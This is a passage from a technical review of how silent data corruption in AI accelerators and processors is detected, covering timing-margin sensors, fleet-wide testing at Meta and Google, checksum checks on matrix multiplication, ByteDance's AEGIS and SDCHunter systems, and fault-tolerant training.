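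Finding the faulty unit is harder because each column of the array adds up the products from all its rows. *FLARE* (2026) locates stuck bits in the weight registers by using test inputs with no common factors. Suppose three rows receive the inputs 3, 5 and 7. A stuck bit changes a weight by a power of two, so a column total that is wrong by 40, or 5 × 8, points to the row that received 5. An operator could then stop using that unit and keep the rest of the array.

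### Sensors for temperature and timing

Self-tests interrupt a circuit's work, whereas sensors can run continuously. The simplest sensor is a thermal diode. At a constant current, the voltage across it falls by about 2 millivolts for each degree Celsius that its spot on the chip warms. The chip uses this temperature reading to slow down before it overheats.

A ring oscillator measures how fast transistors switch. It is a loop with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so the signal can never settle. With 101 inverters that each take 5 picoseconds, the loop oscillates at about 0.99 GHz. If the transistors slow by 1%, a counter records about 100 fewer pulses in 10 microseconds. Heat and low voltage also slow the loop, so engineers can isolate ageing by comparing the loop with a similar one that stays switched off most of the time.

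A replica path, sometimes called a canary circuit, is a copy of one of the chip's slowest paths with a little extra delay, so it should fail before the real path does. But the copy sits in a different place, may have different manufacturing variations and doesn't process the same data, so it can age differently.

Monitors on real paths avoid this problem. They send a copy of the signal through a short extra delay and check whether both versions arrive before the clock edge. Suppose the clock period is 1.00 nanosecond, the path takes 0.90 and the monitor adds 0.05. If ageing slows the path to 0.96 nanoseconds, the delayed copy arrives at 1.01 nanoseconds, after the clock edge. The monitor then raises an alarm while the real result is still correct.

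The chip can respond by slowing its clock or raising its voltage. A clock period of 1.05 nanoseconds restores 0.09 nanoseconds of margin. Raising the supply from 0.80 to 0.83 V shortens the path delay to about 0.91 nanoseconds, according to the earlier delay formula with a threshold of 0.30 V. The higher voltage uses more power and speeds up ageing. Voltage droops need the faster circuits described earlier. For slower changes, a Siemens engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* describes a system that switches from normal work to a full self-test when the margin gets too small.

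The strongest claims for these monitors come from companies that sell them. In the same article, a founder of proteanTecs says that timing margin is a great predictor of failure and that her company's product can completely prevent chips from reaching that point. In Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*, a proteanTecs executive adds that canary circuits often miss the margins of the real critical paths. The criticism makes technical sense, but it also applies to proteanTecs's product if a defect lies on a path without a monitor. A monitor also provides no information about a path whose signal doesn't change.

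No one appears to have independently measured how many defective accelerators these monitors catch. The nearest evidence is from *SDCs in the Wild*, which found that the defective GPUs it studied also looked healthy in their hardware exceptions, performance counters and status registers. None of these indicators measures timing margin, so margin monitors might do better.

### Testing whole fleets

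Operators can also run test programs that perform known calculations and check the answers. Most published experience comes from fleets of ordinary processors. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes two such programs at Meta. Fleetscanner runs for minutes at a time on machines that are already out of service, for example for a software upgrade or repair. Ripple runs alongside normal work and takes well under a second.

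Frequent short tests found most of the faulty processors much sooner than longer, less frequent ones. Meta (2022) reports that Ripple, which runs the short tests, found 70% of the corruption cases in 15 days, while Fleetscanner, which runs the longer ones, took about six months to find the same share. Only Fleetscanner found a further 23%, and only Ripple found the last 7%. (This split comes from the post's table, but its text attributes the whole remaining 30% to Fleetscanner.) Longer tests therefore remain useful, perhaps because some errors appear only under sustained or more intrusive testing. In 2022, machines went through Fleetscanner about once every 180 days, and Meta has since shortened the interval to 45–60 days.

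Tests need to be repeated because a working chip can later develop faults. In one of Meta's experiments, a device performed the same calculation correctly every day for six months and then began to get it wrong. Another way to catch such changes is to build small tests for ageing faults into ordinary programs. *Proactive Runtime Detection of Aging-Related Silent Data Corruptions* (2025) does this for the arithmetic units of a RISC-V processor, and the programs ran 0.8% slower on average.

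Meta's third tool, Hardware Sentinel, analyses exceptions, such as crashes, that applications have already caused and looks for processor cores with unusually many, without running any tests. Meta says it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. Google uses a similar method. It suspects a core if at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes in 30 days happened on that core, with at least five crashes and at least three different functions involved. Repeated crashes in the same function would suggest a software bug instead. According to Mitra and colleagues, further tests confirmed silent corruption in more than 70% of the cores the rule flagged, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

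These figures show how trustworthy an alarm is, not how many faulty processors escape. Mitra and colleagues also show how Google discovered the defective machines on one server platform:

| Method | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| A few days of tests before deployment | 12% |
| Tests in service or during downtime | 29% |
| Crashes and other warning signs | 49% |
| Checks built into users' software | 10% |

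Each row counts only machines that the methods above it missed. Deliberate testing thus accounted for 41% of the discoveries, less than crashes and other symptoms did.

Ketkar and abhijithmp describe in *Proactive prevention* how Google Cloud tests new and repaired GPU machines for hours to days, including with real training tasks, then periodically scans idle machines and monitors the others for warning signs. They give no detection rates for these checks.

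### High coverage, low recall

Fault coverage is the share of modelled faults that a test detects, while recall is the share of defective chips that it finds. A test with 99% coverage can still have low recall if real defects behave differently from the modelled faults. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one class of defects, over 90% of detections cannot be explained by the faults the test patterns were designed to find, so factory tests often find defective chips by luck.

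Rerunning factory tests in service mainly finds chips that have changed since they left the factory. Mitra and colleagues report that 29% of the chips Google returned as defective failed tests they had previously passed, so a rerun should catch chips like these. Vendors found no fault in another 36%. The returned chips were a hand-picked minority, and some may have been healthy, so neither figure measures recall for the whole fleet.

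*SDCs in the Wild* gives a more direct comparison for GPUs. ByteDance ran several existing methods on GPUs that it had confirmed as defective:

| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test that multiplies matrices repeatedly | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Meta's Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% |

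Even the best test missed over 60% of the defective GPUs. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 40, the number of defective GPUs the project had identified, so the 95% confidence interval for the diagnostic tools' detection rate is roughly 18% to 45%. Running all three tests would find between 37.5% of the defective GPUs, if the other two tests add nothing to the best one, and 87.5%, if no two tests find the same GPU.

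Hardware Sentinel's poor result is consistent with Meta's figure, because Meta built the tool for CPUs. A faulty CPU core runs the operating system and is likely to crash it eventually, whereas a faulty GPU mostly does arithmetic, where an error usually produces a wrong number without raising an exception.

A second ByteDance trial, by Lei and colleagues, found an even lower recall. The GPU vendor's diagnostics detected two of eight machines with a history of silent corruption. One of the two had a matrix-multiplication fault that every other method in the comparison also found. According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier paper from the company, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), had put the recall of such diagnostics at about 70%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because with a true recall of 70%, the diagnostics would detect two or fewer of eight machines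 only about 1% of the time.

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to pre-screening, since all eight machines had passed strict stress tests before they entered the training cluster. Suppose a test removes 70 of 100 defective GPUs before deployment. The test is bad at finding the other 30, so its recall among them will be much lower than 70%. Both figures can therefore be right, because the higher one applies to unscreened machines and the lower one to machines already in service.

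The remaining defects are hard to find because they cause errors only for certain inputs. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a processor that correctly calculates 3 × 5 but returns 10 for 3 × 4. A multiplier for 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing one pair per nanosecond would take 585 years. Such defects occur in real chips, including the GPUs described earlier that failed only in certain number formats or ranges of values.

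Errors can also be rare even under suitable workloads. Google checked samples of training work on accelerators it knew to be defective and found a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. A diagnostic test that provoked errors at that rate would have less than a 1% chance of detecting one in eight hours. Stress tests presumably provoke errors more often than ordinary training, but Lei and colleagues report that diagnosing one faulty GPU can already take more than eight hours.

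All these recall figures are probably too high because they leave out defective chips that no method has detected.

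## Checking results while the chip runs

Self-tests miss many chips that miscalculate only on certain inputs. Run-time checks instead examine the results of the chip's real work. The most general check is to do every calculation twice, which at least doubles the computation. Other checks add only a few per cent but cover only certain operations.

### Lockstep and voting

In lockstep, two copies of a circuit receive the same inputs, and a comparator checks their outputs on every clock cycle. If the outputs differ, one copy has made an error, but the comparator cannot determine which. With three copies, a voter passes on the value that at least two of them agree on, so work can continue. Two copies need at least twice the area and power of a single circuit, and three copies need at least three times as much.

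Lockstep catches faults of any duration as long as they affect only one copy. A voltage droop can upset both copies in the same way, so designers often run one copy a few cycles behind the other. This delay doesn't help with design errors, which affect both copies.

In *Trikarenos*, Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024) used particle beams to test a microcontroller with three lockstep cores. The chip is not an AI accelerator, but the results show what voting can and cannot protect. When one core's output differs from the others', the chip saves the cores' contents to memory through the voter and reloads all three from the corrected copy. This takes about 600 clock cycles, or 4.8 microseconds at 125 MHz. The memory has ECC and a circuit that continuously scans for flipped bits.

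During 55 minutes in a proton beam, the chip had 8,249 memory errors and corrected them all. It also recovered from 11 core errors and crashed once. The team traced the crash to the debug module, which had no protection. In a separate neutron test, the chip corrected 18,786 memory errors and 13 core errors without crashing. Neither test produced a wrong result.

The beam tests are weaker evidence for voting than they seem, because three cores are a larger target than one. A single core would have suffered only about four of the 11 errors, and some of those might have been harmless. Clearer evidence comes from a simulation in which Rogenmoser and colleagues flipped 100,000 single bits in the chip's registers. None of the 34,524 flips inside the cores caused a failure. Flips elsewhere caused 904 failures, 73% of them in the interconnect that links the cores to memory and other parts.

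The three cores can also work independently, which makes the chip up to 2.96 times as fast. Few accelerator makers would give up that much speed. The largest compute dies have no room for a second set of multipliers, so lockstep would roughly halve their throughput. Lockstep is more practical for small controllers.

A program can instead run each instruction twice on the same circuit. *RangeGuard* describes one such scheme for GPUs, SwapCodes, which uses the registers' ECC to help detect transient errors. Repetition is less reliable at catching a defective multiplier, which may give the same wrong answer both times.

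### Checking a matrix product with sums

Matrix multiplication has a much cheaper check. Let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The order in which one groups a chain of matrix products does not change the result, so

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side adds up each row of B first and then multiplies A by those sums, so it never uses the finished product. If the two sides differ, there was an error in the calculation.

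If A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where a semicolon starts a new row, their product is [19 22; 43 50], with row sums of 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

The same method works for columns. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by B gives 62 and 72, the column sums of the product. Suppose the chip returns 58 instead of 50:

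| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The second row and the second column each add up to 8 too much, so the error must be in the entry where they cross. Subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiplications, and a row check adds 4,096² more, or 0.02%. The total overhead is higher because the chip also has to add up the results and move data.

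The check misses some errors. If one value in a row is too large by 8 and another is too small by 8, the row sum is still correct, although the column sums reveal the error. If a bit in B flips before the multiplication, both sides of the comparison use the same wrong B and still match, so the inputs need ECC. The check also doesn't apply to steps other than matrix products, such as normalisation.

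### Why rounding blurs the test

The two sums match exactly with integers, but they can differ with floating-point numbers because those are rounded. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. If a row consists of two results that should both be 257, the chip stores each as 256, and the row adds up to 512 instead of 514 even though nothing is broken. The check therefore has to ignore differences below a threshold.

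The classical threshold is K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the format's relative rounding error. It is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, notes that for K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula gives no valid threshold for bfloat16, the format most training uses.

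Ma and colleagues ran into this problem on their 15 defective servers. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy servers. In 32-bit format, according to Khosla, it missed the corruption on 14 of the 15 defective servers because the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

Khosla instead measured about 80 million row differences on a healthy NVIDIA T4 GPU and set a threshold meant to cause one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. That rate required extrapolating well beyond the data. Khosla then flipped single bits in finished bfloat16 products:

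| Position of the flipped bit | Detected, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 166 |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 |
| Sign bit | 156 |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 |

The check caught 76% of the exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. Many of the missed flips probably shrank a number, which changes it by no more than its own size. The missed mantissa flips matter less, since low-order bits rarely affect a model.

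A simple threshold test can also miss the worst errors, those that produce NaN, because NaN compared with any number counts as "not greater". Khosla's own analysis initially contained this mistake, which understated detection by up to 14 percentage points. Thresholds also differ between chips. *V-ABFT* (2026) recommends measuring the largest normal difference over 100,000 trials and adding 20%. Its bfloat16 reference value for Huawei's Ascend 910B is eight times the value for NVIDIA's H100.

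### AEGIS: cheap checks first, confirmation later

AEGIS is the software that detected ByteDance's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. It runs low-overhead checks during training and verifies suspicious results later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

To reduce rounding noise, AEGIS takes its sums before the final rounding. A GPU's matrix units usually multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit format, and only then round the total to bfloat16. Lei and colleagues compared the two options by adding errors of known size to calculations. The table gives each error as a multiple of the typical difference between the two 32-bit sums:

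| Size of the injected error | Detected with bfloat16 sums | Detected with 32-bit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 0% | 98% |
| 10 × | 19% | 100% |
| 100 × | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 × | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 × | 100% | 100% |

These results show how small an error the check can detect, but not what share of defective GPUs it finds. In production, none of the confirmed detections came from bfloat16 sums, which supports the choice of format.

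AEGIS has a separate check for attention, the operation in which a language model combines information from different words. During training, the backward pass multiplies the transpose of the attention weights, P, by a matrix of gradients, dO, to get another matrix, dV. Each row of P adds up to 1, so each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. For example, if P = [0.25 0.75; 0.5 0.5] and dO is a single column of 4 and 8, then dV is 5 and 7, and both columns add up to 12. If a fault changes 0.75 to 0.5, dV becomes 5 and 6, which add up to 11.

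When a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS saves the few rows needed to repeat the calculation. The threshold doubles after an alarm and falls again during periods without alarms. Large models are usually split across GPUs that work in sequence, so each GPU regularly waits for its neighbours. AEGIS repeats the calculation during these waits and reports an error only if the two results differ by at least one bit.

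AEGIS also uses calculations that training already performs twice. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. On a healthy GPU with a fixed order of operations, both versions must be identical. AEGIS combines all the values in each version with exclusive-or to get a short fingerprint, then compares the two fingerprints. It needs to check only the last result in a chain, because an earlier error would normally change that result too. This method can check normalisation and other steps that checksums cannot.

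The repeated and recalculated results both appear to come from the same GPU, so the check would miss a defect that produced exactly the same wrong answer twice. This may partly explain why all 18 confirmed incidents were intermittent.

Lei and colleagues ran a training task ten times on each of the eight machines. AEGIS detected all eight, whereas the vendor's diagnostics had detected only two. No single check in AEGIS detected them all. The sample is so small that this result is compatible with a true detection rate of 63%. It also favours AEGIS, because AEGIS had originally caught at least some of the machines.

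In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. It kept the slowdown this low by checking only a sample of the matrix products. Checking all of them with row sums added 1.6% overhead on average, and adding column sums raised this to about 2.4%. AEGIS is known to have missed one faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the model's main stack of layers, where AEGIS had no checks. It also caught a software bug that was overwriting memory, because a bug can change the result of a repeated calculation, as a hardware fault can.

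### SDCHunter: replaying a suspicious run

AEGIS checks continuously, while SDCHunter, the system described in *SDCs in the Wild*, starts after engineers notice a problem such as a jump in the loss. SDCHunter then replays the same training steps on different GPUs and looks for the first difference.

Replay works only if healthy GPUs give identical results, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. In 32-bit floating point, the order of addition can change the result. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and a network fault can change the order between machines. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculations and messages, and records the random choices, during normal training as well as replay. This changed the time per step by less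 than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

The search has two stages. SDCHunter first divides the cluster into two replicas and gives both the same data. It compares fingerprints only where one group of layers passes its results to the next. When two replicas disagree, it runs a third on spare machines to break the tie, as a third lockstep core does. The training job can then resume without the suspicious machines, usually within an hour.

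In the second stage, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, and compares their results layer by layer. The first value that differs identifies the defective GPU. Such detailed checks would be too slow to run across the whole cluster. Checking only the communication between GPUs added 4.3% to the running time, while checking every layer added 37% and checking every operation added 684%. Heavy monitoring also made two defective GPUs produce fewer errors, presumably because it changed the timing of their work.

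ByteDance reports that SDCHunter resolved 40 incidents and identified 40 defective GPUs. In tests with 128 and 512 GPUs, its overhead was between 1.1% and 3.9%. The paper gives it 100% coverage of real defective GPUs, but these were the GPUs it had already helped to confirm. The injection test is more informative:

| Method | Injected errors detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss | 16% | 127 steps |
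| Watching the size of the gradients | 17% | 109 steps |
| Checking the optimiser's stored values against calculated limits | 33% | 25 steps |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 steps |

SDCHunter's main limitation is that something has to trigger it. Only three of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found caused a visible failure, so the other 15 might never have prompted a replay. SDCHunter can also miss rare errors, because its first stage replays fewer than 100 steps. If a GPU has a 1% chance of making an error in each step, 100 steps will reveal an error only 63% of the time.

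Ma and colleagues suggest a continuous version of the same idea, in which one spare replica repeats the work of a different replica at each step and compares the gradients. In a job with 128 replicas, this would add about 0.8% to the hardware and check each replica once every 128 steps. It would eventually catch a GPU that often makes errors, but would miss most one-off errors.

An option with less overhead is to watch for abnormal updates and repeat the latest step when one appears. Altenbernd and colleagues found that this effectively limited the damage from injected faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It helps less if the repeated step runs on the same defective GPU.

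### Catching late signals and ignoring small errors

Some run-time checks are meant mainly to save energy. A chip that can catch late signals needs a smaller safety margin, so it can run at a lower voltage.

Timing-error flip-flops, often called Razor flip-flops, store each signal at the clock edge and again slightly later. Suppose the clock period is 1.00 nanosecond, the second sample is taken at 1.10 nanoseconds, and a signal on a slowed path arrives at 1.04 nanoseconds. The first sample is wrong but the second is right, so the circuit can detect the mismatch and recover the correct value. The margin monitors described earlier raise an alarm before the first error, whereas these flip-flops detect errors after they happen. They cannot detect a signal that arrives after 1.10 nanoseconds, or a wrong value that arrives on time.

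They are also hard to use in a large accelerator. A systolic array of 256 × 256 multipliers with 32-bit accumulators has about two million accumulator bits. Its units work in step, so pausing one to fix an error can stall many others. *ReaLM* and a paper by Li and colleagues both conclude that the method scales poorly, but the two papers share several researchers and promote an alternative.

*ReaLM* uses a statistical checksum. It assumes a language model that multiplies 8-bit integers, so the checksums have no rounding noise. The method ignores small errors, counts larger ones, and repeats the calculation at normal voltage only if there are too many larger ones. *ReaLM* sets its limits to allow the model's perplexity to rise by up to 0.3 or its accuracy to fall by up to 0.5%.

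In a simulated 14-nanometre array, the extra circuits increased area by 1.42% and power use by 1.79%. For one of the attention calculations in a small language model running at 0.72 V, the checks reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29. Energy use was up to 36% lower than with earlier methods, depending on the calculation.

The most sensitive calculations here needed 0.82–0.83 V, close to the normal 0.9 V, and saved only 2–3%. They would probably limit the saving for a whole model, as with the adaptive voltage scheme of Xie and colleagues.

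These sensitive calculations all feed into a normalisation step, which divides a list of numbers by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. Suppose a list contains 4,096 values of about 1 and a fault turns one of them into 1,000. The root mean square rises to about 16, so normalisation shrinks the correct values to about a sixteenth of what they should be. An error elsewhere in the model may affect only a few values.

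### Relying on the network's tolerance

Some designers argue that such checks are unnecessary because neural networks tolerate errors. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues trained on defective servers worked normally. In another experiment, from *SDCs in the Wild*, changing 10% of the values in training by 1% or 10% initially altered the loss by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

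But this tolerance has limits that are hard to predict. One of Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned models got every question wrong. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that frequent faults made unprotected training diverge. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) points out that a language model generates each word from the previous ones, so one error can affect the rest of the answer.

In simulation, language models can be trained to tolerate hardware faults. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) of MIT trained thousands of language models with up to 930 million parameters on simulated faulty hardware. The hardware randomly dropped groups of four products from matrix multiplications, with a probability of up to 20%. Ordinary models broke down under these faults, and at high enough fault rates, those trained on more data did worse. Models trained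 with the faults lost almost no capacity as long as the fault rate in use did not exceed the rate in training.

McCourt and colleagues measured how large a fault-free model would need to be to match each fault-trained model, as a fraction of the fault-trained model's size. This fraction fell as models grew, then rose, so larger models tolerated faults better beyond a certain size. If the trend continues, very large models could run on cheap, unreliable chips, but testing this at 100 billion parameters would take about 100 million GPU-hours. Fault-trained models also need more training data to reach the same quality.

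Checks are still needed, because this result comes from a simulated chip that detects its own errors and replaces the affected products with zero. Without detection, errors of any size could enter the model's calculations. The chip detects errors by carrying a remainder alongside each number. For example, 12 and 10 leave remainders of 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Their product, 120, must leave the same remainder as 5 × 3 = 15, which is 1. If a flipped bit changes 120 to 124, the remainder is 5, and the chip discards the result. This check always catches a single flipped bit, because the flip changes the number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7. In a 12-bit example, a three-bit remainder added only a few per cent to the circuit.

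*RangeGuard* also describes Ranger, a simpler way to limit large errors, which records the normal range of values in each layer and clips later values to that range. A number that jumps from 0.2 to 10³⁷ then does much less harm, but Ranger does not correct errors within the normal range. Tolerance of errors is therefore most useful alongside a check that removes large ones.

### Which checks suit which device

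A car cannot go back to a checkpoint, so it has to detect an error before acting on the result. Lockstep suits the small processors that control braking and steering, because it raises an alarm within a few clock cycles. Duplicating the whole accelerator would be expensive, so checksums are a better fit for its matrix multiplications, especially if the network uses integers. Range limits or repeated calculations can check the other steps. No one appears to have published measurements of whether this combination reaches the 99% coverage that ASIL D requires. Average accuracy under random faults is not enough evidence of safety, because a rare, severe error could make the car crash.

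In a phone, a wrong result is usually less dangerous, and battery life matters more. Clipping and the network's tolerance for errors may be enough for tasks such as sorting photos. Statistical checksums would be worthwhile if they let the chip lower its voltage, but those in *ReaLM* cover only part of the computation. When a language model serves a single user, it mostly multiplies a matrix by one vector at a time, often in separate circuits that the checksums do not protect.

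Phones and robots are also hard to repair, so it would help if they could keep working with a damaged accelerator. *Oobleck* (Wilks, Li and Balkind, 2025) splits accelerators into stages and replaces a broken stage with software. An accelerator for Fourier transforms was 13.5 times as fast as software when intact and about five times as fast with one broken stage. The paper does not test a neural processor, and the method needs a separate check to find the fault first.

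A training cluster can tolerate delayed detection because it can return to a checkpoint. Continuous checks such as those in AEGIS suit it best. If a check fails or the loss looks abnormal, replay can locate the faulty GPU. On a job with 10,000 GPUs, an overhead of 0.86% uses the capacity of about 86 GPUs, whereas running the whole job twice would take another 10,000.
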